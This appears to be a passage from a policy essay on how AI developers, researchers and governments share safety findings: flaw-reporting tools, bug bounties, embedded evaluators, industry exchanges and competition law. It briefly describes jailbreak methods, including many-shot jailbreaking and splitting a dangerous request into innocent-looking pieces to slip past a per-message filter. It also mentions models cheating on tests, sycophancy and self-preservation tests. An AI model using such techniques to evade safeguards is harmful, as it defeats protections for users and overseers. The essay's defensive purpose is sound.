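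Approved researchers are also targets for thieves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A stolen key to models without safeguards would be much more dangerous, so companies should limit what each key can do and watch for unusual use.

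Researchers acting in good faith can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that model activity had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. In some tests of this kind, the model's safeguards are deliberately lowered. The 2024 conditions require researchers not to disrupt other systems, but a model acting on its own can disrupt them without the researchers intending it. A safe harbour for testing agents should therefore require an isolated test environment.

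The conditions protect least against someone who wants dangerous knowledge. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the person keeps that knowledge even if they are later found to have acted in bad faith. Advance approval is worth the delay for this small class of tests. For most other flaws, attackers already ignore the terms of service, so a ban on testing mainly stops people who would have reported what they found.

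### Standard flaw reports and FLARE-AI

Even a researcher with full legal protection may not know where to report a flaw. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports and coordinated disclosure for AI. They defined a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition includes flaws that have not yet hurt anyone and flaws that involve no attacker.

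FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool whose code is public, puts much of this into practice. Longpre and colleagues first reviewed 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They found five problems:

- Researchers often did not know that the reporting channels existed or how they worked.
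- The systems accepted different kinds of flaws and classified them in incompatible ways.
- They asked for different information, from 7 fields on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from the research organisation MITRE, and often left out details that engineers needed.
- Recipients rarely passed reports on to other affected companies.
- Only one of the 12 gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess or submit as evidence.

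Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but the paper found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The first two answers determine which questions follow. A full report has up to 30 fields, but only six are required, including the system, a description of the flaw and its likely impact. Optional fields cover the steps needed to reproduce the flaw, supporting evidence and the reporter's plans for publication.

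The details in a flaw report matter because one model can behave differently in different products. Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' software. An engineer who knows only that "Claude" failed may not be able to reproduce the failure.

FLARE-AI turns a reporter's answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. When she names a model, it suggests the developer, security coordinators and incident databases that might need the report. FLARE-AI then sends the file to the ones she chooses, through an automatic connection or an official email address. She can also download the report and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The design gives developers the full technical details but gives incident databases only public information, which matters because a working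 jailbreak should not go straight into a public database.

A researcher who used Anthropic's form, Google's form and OpenAI's security form would have to fill in at least 17 required fields (5, 8 and 4, respectively), compared with 6 on FLARE-AI. Filling in 11 fewer fields saves a little work, but not having to find three addresses and work out three sets of rules probably helps more.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. Its developers tested early versions by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had found before, then corrected confusing terms and added missing options such as "unknown". They left measuring the tool's effect on reporting rates and response times to future research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, and several organisations have agreed to receive its reports, but a company can still ignore the reports it receives.

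### A flaw shared by three vendors

The timeline below is invented. It assumes that three AI companies, or vendors, have adopted safe harbours and that an independent coordinator is helping. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University plays this role for software.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A university researcher finds a way past the safeguards of Vendor A's model. |
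| 2–3 March | She tries it on models from Vendors B and C, using harmless test requests. It works, and she stops. |
| 4 March | She sends one report to all three vendors and the coordinator, and proposes to publish on 2 June, 90 days later. |
| 5 March | Vendor C's abuse filter suspends her account because of the tests. |
| 11 March | Vendor C restores the account after an appeal. Vendors A and B confirm the flaw. |
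| 18 March | Vendor C replies that its bug bounty does not cover the flaw. The coordinator contacts C's safety team, which confirms it four days later. |
| 15 April | Vendor A introduces a fix without announcing it. |
| 6 May | Vendor B does the same. |
| 24 May | Vendor C asks for four more weeks and shows the coordinator a fix in testing. |
| 2 June | The researcher and the vendors describe the type of weakness and tell customers how to protect themselves. |
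| 30 June | Vendor C introduces its fix, and the researcher publishes her paper without any working prompts. |

The researcher needed all three safe harbours because each company's promise covers only tests of its own models. If only A had promised protection, she could have reported the flaw to A and let the coordinator ask B and C to test their own models. This would have been safer for her than testing those models without protection, but B's and C's customers would have waited longer for a fix.

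Vendor A's customers were protected 76 days before Vendor C's. A kept quiet in the meantime because attackers could have learned from an announcement what to try on C. This is a real disadvantage of coordination, since A could not publicly take credit for its work and every company had to wait for the slowest one before announcing.

The deadline gave C a reason to hurry. Research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure by outsiders made software companies fix flaws much faster. The researcher agreed to hold her paper longer because C could show progress, but she still published the warning on time. If C had shown no progress, she could have published the paper on 2 June, still without working prompts. If attackers had started using the method on 10 May, the coordinator should have brought the warning forward and asked C to switch off the affected feature.

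The June warning was also useful to developers that nobody had thought to contact. A fourth company could recognise the weakness from the description and ask the coordinator for details.

### Bug bounties and invited testing

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all run bounties that cover AI, but their scope is often narrow. Google accepts reports of three of the four types of prompt attack it defines, and it sends reports of harmful content to another channel. OpenAI's bounty concentrates on security flaws. In 2024 Anthropic started a bounty for model safety, including jailbreaks, but only people it invited could take part.

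What a researcher may do with a flaw can depend on which reporting channel covers it. The FLARE-AI review found a route to public disclosure on OpenAI's security form but none on its form for reporting harmful content. The company that runs a bounty usually also decides whether a report counts as a flaw. Organisers of a 2024 event at the hacker conference DEF CON tried a fairer method, in which an independent panel settled disputes between the people who reported flaws and those responsible for the model.

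Invited testing gives a few organisations more access, often before a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says these organisations can help its member companies check what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. It recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. Invited testers can find problems before the public is exposed to them, but they have more to lose by annoying the company, which may not invite them again.

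Assessors also have less control over publication than an independent researcher with a 90-day deadline. In 2025 OpenAI said that it supported assessors in publishing detailed work after it had reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy. METR got better terms in a pilot with several AI companies in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but didn't ask for their approval. However, METR removed some supporting details at their request without marking every omission, and it contested relatively few redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. METR deserves credit for admitting this. Readers of other evaluators' reports usually can't tell whether the same thing happened.

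### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An outsider who tests a finished model can see what it does, but an evaluator inside the company can also examine how the model was trained and ask staff about decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had argued for something similar in January, citing industries in which independent auditors read confidential information and publish conclusions the public can rely on.

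The promises did not settle the terms of publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator thezvi sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the arrangements whose publication terms are clearest.

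| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
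| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's access at Anthropic is also limited, and excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. But METR can publish findings about Anthropic's safety practices as well as its models. According to thezvi, none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its safety commitments, and the evaluators can't read its internal Slack messages.

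A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is better than silence, but readers still wouldn't know what was missing.

OpenAI also gave METR access to records and intermediate versions of a model from its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). METR may set its own priorities within that run, although it had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi considers these projects valuable and the partners credible, but concludes that the projects do not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as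 the first phase, so later agreements could still come closer to fulfilling it.

Payment also affects independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it still has a commercial reason to please Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

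Non-profits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. METR can probably afford this, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Smaller groups may not be able to. A shared fund that companies had to pay into, but could not direct, would let evaluators work without relying on donors or the company they are examining. Neither company has proposed such a fund.

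METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. METR had been reviewing such reports since 2025, so the reviews don't show how much the new access helps. In another project, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research had good access to the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing.

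The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Employees will need written assurance that their company can't punish them for what they say in those interviews.

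## Exchanging safety information between competing companies

The university researcher who found a flaw in three vendors' models could report it to all three because she didn't compete with them. A company that finds such a flaw has to give the details to its competitors. The most developed arrangement for this is the one the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs for its members.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

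Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 and tasked it with building secure ways to share safety information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six companies had signed a sharing agreement by March 2025, 20 months after the launch. According to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining what to share and setting up legal protections.

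Members may share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws.** These include jailbreaks, inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats.** These are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
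- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The testers' jailbreak belongs to the first category. The Frontier Model Forum kept the list short so the exchange would bring together the teams that work on these risks. It also warns that a vague mandate can leave those teams with many reports they have no use for.

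The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all of which must be for safety or security. They are detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, strengthening safeguards, finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, planning for incidents, designing evaluations, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies and developing models safely. The last of these includes creating artificial training data to close a known safety gap.

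These limits help to protect intellectual property. A member that receives a report of a jailbreak may train its model to refuse it, but may not use the report to improve the model's general performance. The limits are harder to enforce for capabilities of concern. A company that learns that a rival's unreleased model can plan a complex cyberattack also learns how far ahead the rival is, and its managers can't forget this when they choose a release date. The FMF says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has not said publicly who would rule on a disputed use or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

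### What members say they have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

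The February update said that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May the Frontier Model Forum was making the stronger claim that the information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of the improvements.

Neither account reports how many findings members shared, how many members contributed or how quickly recipients responded. Neither includes a case that an outsider could check from beginning to end. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names and methods, but it does not explain the missing totals. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing whether members had exchanged three findings or 300, while everyone else would learn a lot about whether the agreement works. In May the FMF promised more lessons over the coming months, but by 10 September its *Publications*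 page listed no further update on information sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum has developed a useful framework for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's cyber safeguards. Amazon said the industry had lacked an agreed method for this, and Anthropic also welcomed the framework. A common scale won't settle every dispute like the one over Fable 5, but it lets the parties discuss their disagreements in more specific terms.

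The FMF plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. It is also exploring exchanges with governments and wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

Whether the agreement covers ordinary alignment failures is less clear. Nobody attacked the model in the earlier example, which learned to cheat on its tests, so the failure is not a threat. It may be a weakness, because the first category includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality", but the FMF's examples all involve people who tamper with a model or try to get around its safeguards. It may also be a capability of concern if the model could act autonomously and do great damage. A member that wanted to share the finding could probably argue that it fits one of these categories, but a cautious lawyer could just as easily decide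 that the agreement offers no protection. A milder failure, such as a model that flatters its users, fits the categories even less well.

The permitted uses already include safety research and safe development, so the FMF could fix most of the problem by adding alignment failures to its examples. Members might still hesitate to share such failures, because explaining why a model learned to cheat can reveal more about how a company trains its models than sharing a jailbreak prompt does.

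### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used their internal tests to look for alignment failures in each other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. Each company gave the other API access and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would otherwise have interrupted the tests.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. Many of these tests used long simulated conversations in which another AI model played the user. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming, and conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's.

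Some of the results were unflattering to the company that published them. Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about weapons and drugs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

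These results are not a ranking. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, which it knew better than its rival's. The scenarios were artificial, and a model may behave differently in a finished product with all its safeguards on. The models tested were also becoming dated, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out.

The exercise still had two advantages over a confidential exchange. Anyone could read the results, and neither company could receive information without giving some in return. But it is hard to extend to a whole industry. Six companies all testing one another would need 30 sets of tests, and ten would need 90. Commercial disputes can also get in the way. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although it said it would still allow safety testing.

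### Information Sharing and Analysis Centers

Other industries have exchanged security warnings for much longer. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership organisation, usually a non-profit, that pools information about threats within one industry. The US government called for such centres in 1998, and banks set up one of the first the following year.

Suppose a bank receives emails that carry malicious software. Its security team sends the centre the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the software and a short description. The bank can usually ask the centre to withhold its name. The centre's analysts compare the report with others, add what they know about the attackers, attach a Traffic Light Protocol label and send an alert to the members. Much of this is in a standard format that security software can read, so another bank may block the emails within minutes.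 Members who see the same attack report it, so the analysts can tell whether it is spreading.

Banks find it fairly easy to share warnings about attacks because the same criminals threaten all of them, and a warning seldom reflects badly on the bank that sends it. AI developers are in the same position when a foreign intelligence service tries to steal their models. But when they report a jailbreak or an alignment failure, they admit a fault in their own product. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI would therefore probably receive plenty of reports about attackers at first, and fewer about model behavior.

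The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Gekker and colleagues recommend something broader than a typical ISAC, with systems that connect AI companies to other industries and governments. They also want governments to give AI companies classified intelligence, because the companies face state attacks that none of them can handle alone. The experts who ranked information sharing second in importance ranked it only sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked a public library of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. Users of a library need to trust each other much less, so it may be a sensible place to start.

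### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that connects AI companies with federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. An executive order of 2 June had required the government to set it up. Lau and colleagues report that the Treasury leads Gold Eagle, with contributions from the Department of Homeland Security, its cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon.

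Gold Eagle deals with software flaws that advanced AI models discover. If a developer's model finds a flaw in a program that controls water pumps, the developer may not know which utilities use the program. A clearinghouse can tell the software's maker and warn the utilities. Gold Eagle thus provides the contact between industries that a hospital or bank usually lacks, but only for a narrow purpose. If a hospital caught a model giving dangerous medical advice, it would be reporting a flaw in the AI itself, which Gold Eagle's announced purpose does not clearly include.

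Operators may also be careful about what they tell a government clearinghouse. The office that supervises national banks is part of the Treasury, so a bank might hesitate to tell Gold Eagle that it had left a known vulnerability unpatched for months. A warning is also only useful to an operator with the staff to act on it. AI models can find flaws faster than a small utility can install patches, so the clearinghouse will have to say which flaws are urgent.

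| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Six large companies | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Outsiders can't check the results |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Two developers | Alignment test results | A single round, on models that soon became outdated |
| ISAC | Companies in one industry | Signs of attacks and advice on defence | Suits attacks better than model behaviour |
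| Gold Eagle | Agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies | Software flaws that AI models find | Faults in the AI models themselves |

### From one company's report to another's repair

There is little public evidence of a finding passing through any of these channels. The closest example predates the FMF agreement. The Frontier Model Forum says it helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. One of those jailbreaks may have been many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic described in a 2024 paper. It fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an AI answers harmful questions, so that the model continues the pattern. Anthropic said it had told researchers at competing companies before publishing, but what those companies then changed is not public.

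An invented case shows what a complete record could look like. The testers from the earlier example work for Company A, and the companies belong to an exchange with rules like the FMF's.

On Monday the testers write a report containing the prompts, the steps for reproducing the jailbreak and a description of the filter that worked best against it. They include a severity rating instead of the jailbreak's success rate on their own model, because rivals don't need that figure to fix their models and might use it in sales. A company lawyer confirms that the report contains nothing about prices, customers or release dates. On Tuesday the exchange's coordinator labels it AMBER+STRICT and sends it to a named security contact at each of the other five companies.

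Company B confirms receipt on Wednesday and tries the jailbreak on its own model with 50 harmless test requests. It works on 21 of them (42%). B's filter checks each message separately, so it misses a dangerous request split into innocent-looking pieces. By the following Wednesday, B has a filter that reads the whole conversation, and the jailbreak works on only 3 of 50 requests (6%). But the new filter also blocks many legitimate questions from security professionals. B spends another five days correcting this and releases the corrected filter on Monday, two weeks after the testers wrote their report.

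Company B then sends the coordinator its before-and-after figures and an outline of the new filter. Company A learns from these that its own filter has the same weakness, and improves it. A has now benefited from its own contribution, which should make its lawyers more willing to approve the next report.

Company C replies that the jailbreak failed all 50 times, which is encouraging but does not prove that C is safe. If the true success rate were 6%, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The result therefore makes a rate above roughly 6% unlikely, but the rate could be lower and an attacker who can try thousands of times might still succeed. The coordinator suggests that C run more tests with different wording.

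Company D does not answer. The coordinator calls after a week and finds that the company's security contact has left. A company can miss a warning this way without anyone intending to ignore it, so the coordinator should check the contact list regularly and require each company to name a backup contact.

The coordinator could use this record to publish that four of five recipients had responded within a week and at least one had made a repair within 14 days, without revealing the jailbreak or identifying any company.

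### The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, the government would oversee the body, industry would fund it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it.

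Two months later, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks about such a body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed on 15 September that the companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he saw no need for an exemption from competition law, though two senators had proposed a narrow one.

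By 24 September, the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had tentatively named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李's Chinese summary of the report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

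SAFA would support outside testing before release, certify auditors, set rules for how developers report safety incidents and spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the American AI safety institute lacked the resources to do all the testing frontier models need.

The lack of oversight looks more serious when SAFA is compared with FINRA. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. But a company that disliked SAFA's findings could presumably leave. Stan notes that the reports do not specify what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

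SAFA would also be a different kind of organisation from the FMF's exchange. If its standards on incident reporting led to penalties or bad publicity, members would have a reason to share less with each other. The FMF raises the same objection to badly drafted reporting laws. The companies could avoid this by keeping the exchange separate from SAFA and barring SAFA's staff from reading what members share there.

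Other agreements have since brought in more companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that they agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined a declaration known as the Paris call, but Google and Meta did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the ten companies promised to provide early warnings and follow common technical standards.

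*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, published by CNA, reports that the companies in the White House accord agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines cover each company's own monitoring and controls, and none requires a company to tell another about a flaw. It is unclear whether SAFA would write these standards or add others.

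### Companies that take without giving

A member of an exchange can collect everyone else's warnings and contribute none. The sharing game at the beginning showed why a member benefits from this when others can't detect it, and a company that reports nothing can always claim it found no problems.

The coordinator can roughly test that claim. Suppose six companies are equally likely to make each finding. The chance that a given company makes none of the first six is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, so silence at that stage means little. After 24 findings the chance is (5/6)²⁴, or about 1.3%, and the coordinator should ask questions. In reality, a company with a small testing team will find less than one with a large team, so the coordinator needs to know how much testing each company does. Companies can also contribute in other ways, as Company B did in the example when it found nothing itself but returned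 a better filter.

Free riding also does less damage in safety information sharing than in most shared projects, because a company that uses another's warning to repair its model protects its users even if it never contributes. Better penalties than excluding the company include telling its board that it has contributed nothing, or withholding shared research tools while still sending it urgent warnings.

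### Smaller and foreign developers

The FMF agreement covers six companies, all American or owned by American companies. Mistral, Cohere, xAI and the Chinese developers are not part of it, although attackers can try the same jailbreaks on their models. Excluding them can also give members a commercial advantage, because cautious customers have a reason to buy only from members if members fix shared flaws weeks before anyone else hears of them.

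One argument for keeping the group small is that it lowers the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given finding, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 25% with 29 (1 − 0.99²⁹). People in a small group also get to know each other, which makes them more willing to admit mistakes.

This argument supports restricting working prompts, but not basic warnings. The exchange could send full details to companies that pass a security check, and send a much wider group a description of the weakness with advice on defence. Company B's main lesson, that a filter should read whole conversations, would help a small developer, and an attacker would learn fairly little from it. Admission to the group that gets full details should depend on whether a company can keep a secret and act on a warning, with no minimum for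 revenue or computing power. Foreign companies may face legal barriers that an exchange can't remove, but many of them could still join the wider group.

### The charge that incumbents write the rules

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but asking who writes them and whose interests they protect. 李 reports similar worries within the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may have little say in its standards. SAFA was not expected to assess Meta's models or many open ones at first, but once those models became capable enough, it could assess them under rules written by their developers' competitors.

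The companies can reply that they understand frontier models better than anyone else, and that someone has to pay for the work. Hassabis argued that a standards body needs substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire first-rate experts and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. The three companies also asked for government involvement before they decided to proceed without it. Waiting is also risky, because models keep getting more capable while Congress and the White House disagree about what to do.

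This reply is a reason for the companies to supply money and expertise, but not for them to control the standards. Hassabis's own proposal included government oversight and independent staff to prevent such control. Without a government overseer, SAFA could publish its draft standards for comment, give smaller and open-source developers a share of the votes, and set fees according to revenue. It would also need rules on conflicts of interest. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. A body that certifies auditors could benefit from her knowledge, but she would have to stay out of any decision about METR or its rivals.

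Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). That would keep rivals from writing each other's rules, but a company can't fix a flaw that only its competitor has noticed. Meta belongs to the FMF's information exchange while opposing a common standards body, which suggests that companies can join one without supporting the other. The charge that incumbents use coordination to shut out smaller companies is also much weaker against an exchange, because a warning about a jailbreak doesn't stop a small company from selling its model, whereas a standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet might.

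## Staying within competition law

In the invented case above, a lawyer checked that Company A's jailbreak report contained nothing about prices, customers or release dates before the company sent it to five competitors. She was worried about competition law, known in the US as antitrust law. It rarely stops a company from telling a rival about a flaw, but an agreement between rivals to delay a dangerous model may be illegal, even if they all want to protect the public.

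### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans separate businesses from making agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. An agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from what companies told each other and then did. Section 1 does not apply to a company that decides on its own to hold back a model.

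Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The person suing only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

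Because the penalties are severe, a lawyer may refuse to approve a conversation that is very probably legal. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers who lost money can sue for three times their loss. If a court found that a joint delay had cost customers, say, $100 million, it would award them $300 million, and they could collect all of it from one of the companies.

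In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court limited the use of safety to justify restricting competition. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing for a project on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument. In its view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry that disagrees has to ask Congress to change the law.

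An AI company that defends a joint delay by arguing that competition makes everyone release models too early makes much the same argument as the engineers. It would do better to show that an agreement helps competition. For example, a common safety test lets customers compare models and gives developers a reason to improve them. A court can consider safety when customers choose between products on that basis, but probably won't accept it as a reason for companies to stop competing.

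### Four kinds of cooperation

The table lists conduct from safest to riskiest. The ratings are estimates because the law on AI safety cooperation is largely untested.

| Conduct | What each company still decides alone | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Telling rivals about a vulnerability | Whether to fix it, what to build, when to release and what to charge | Rule of reason, with low risk |
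| Agreeing on a test method | Whether a result is good enough for release | Rule of reason, with more risk if the test favours its designers |
| Setting a common release threshold | How to meet the threshold | Uncertain, with high risk if companies bind each other to it |
| Agreeing to slow development | Very little about the pace of its work | Possibly illegal per se |

A company that receives a vulnerability report can repair the flaw or ignore it, and can still release a better model the next day. Its customers lose nothing and may get a safer product. An agreement to slow development, by contrast, only works if the companies stop competing on speed, so customers have to wait longer for better models. Schnabel and Crane, who want to legalise such agreements, accept in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security) that coordinating limited releases could look like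 a restriction on output. They add that public safety arguments do not fare well under the rule of reason.

A shared threshold for releasing models is hard to classify under competition law. aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it. Companies can reduce this risk by consulting smaller developers and leaving everyone free to reject the threshold. If they promise each other not to release models that fall below it, the arrangement starts to resemble an agreement to delay releases.

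A phone call can move from legally safe to risky conduct within minutes. Suppose the head of safety at Company A calls her counterpart at Company B about the jailbreak, and they compare filters. He mentions that B's next model comes out on 3 May and probably has the same flaw. She offers to hold back A's model until B has a fix if he will delay too. They are now negotiating release dates, although either company could have decided to wait on its own. He should refuse, end the call and tell B's lawyers. A written agenda and a lawyer on the line would have made the offer less likely.

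### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement can still be legal if it meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. In principle, this defence is available for any agreement, whereas American courts allow no defence of a per se violation.

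In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, because this would save buyers electricity and reduce pollution. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A joint delay of a powerful but dangerous AI model could resemble both agreements, since it would hold back a product that is more capable but less safe, so companies can't be sure how the Commission would treat it. An American exemption would not protect them in Europe.

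### Existing ways to reduce the risk

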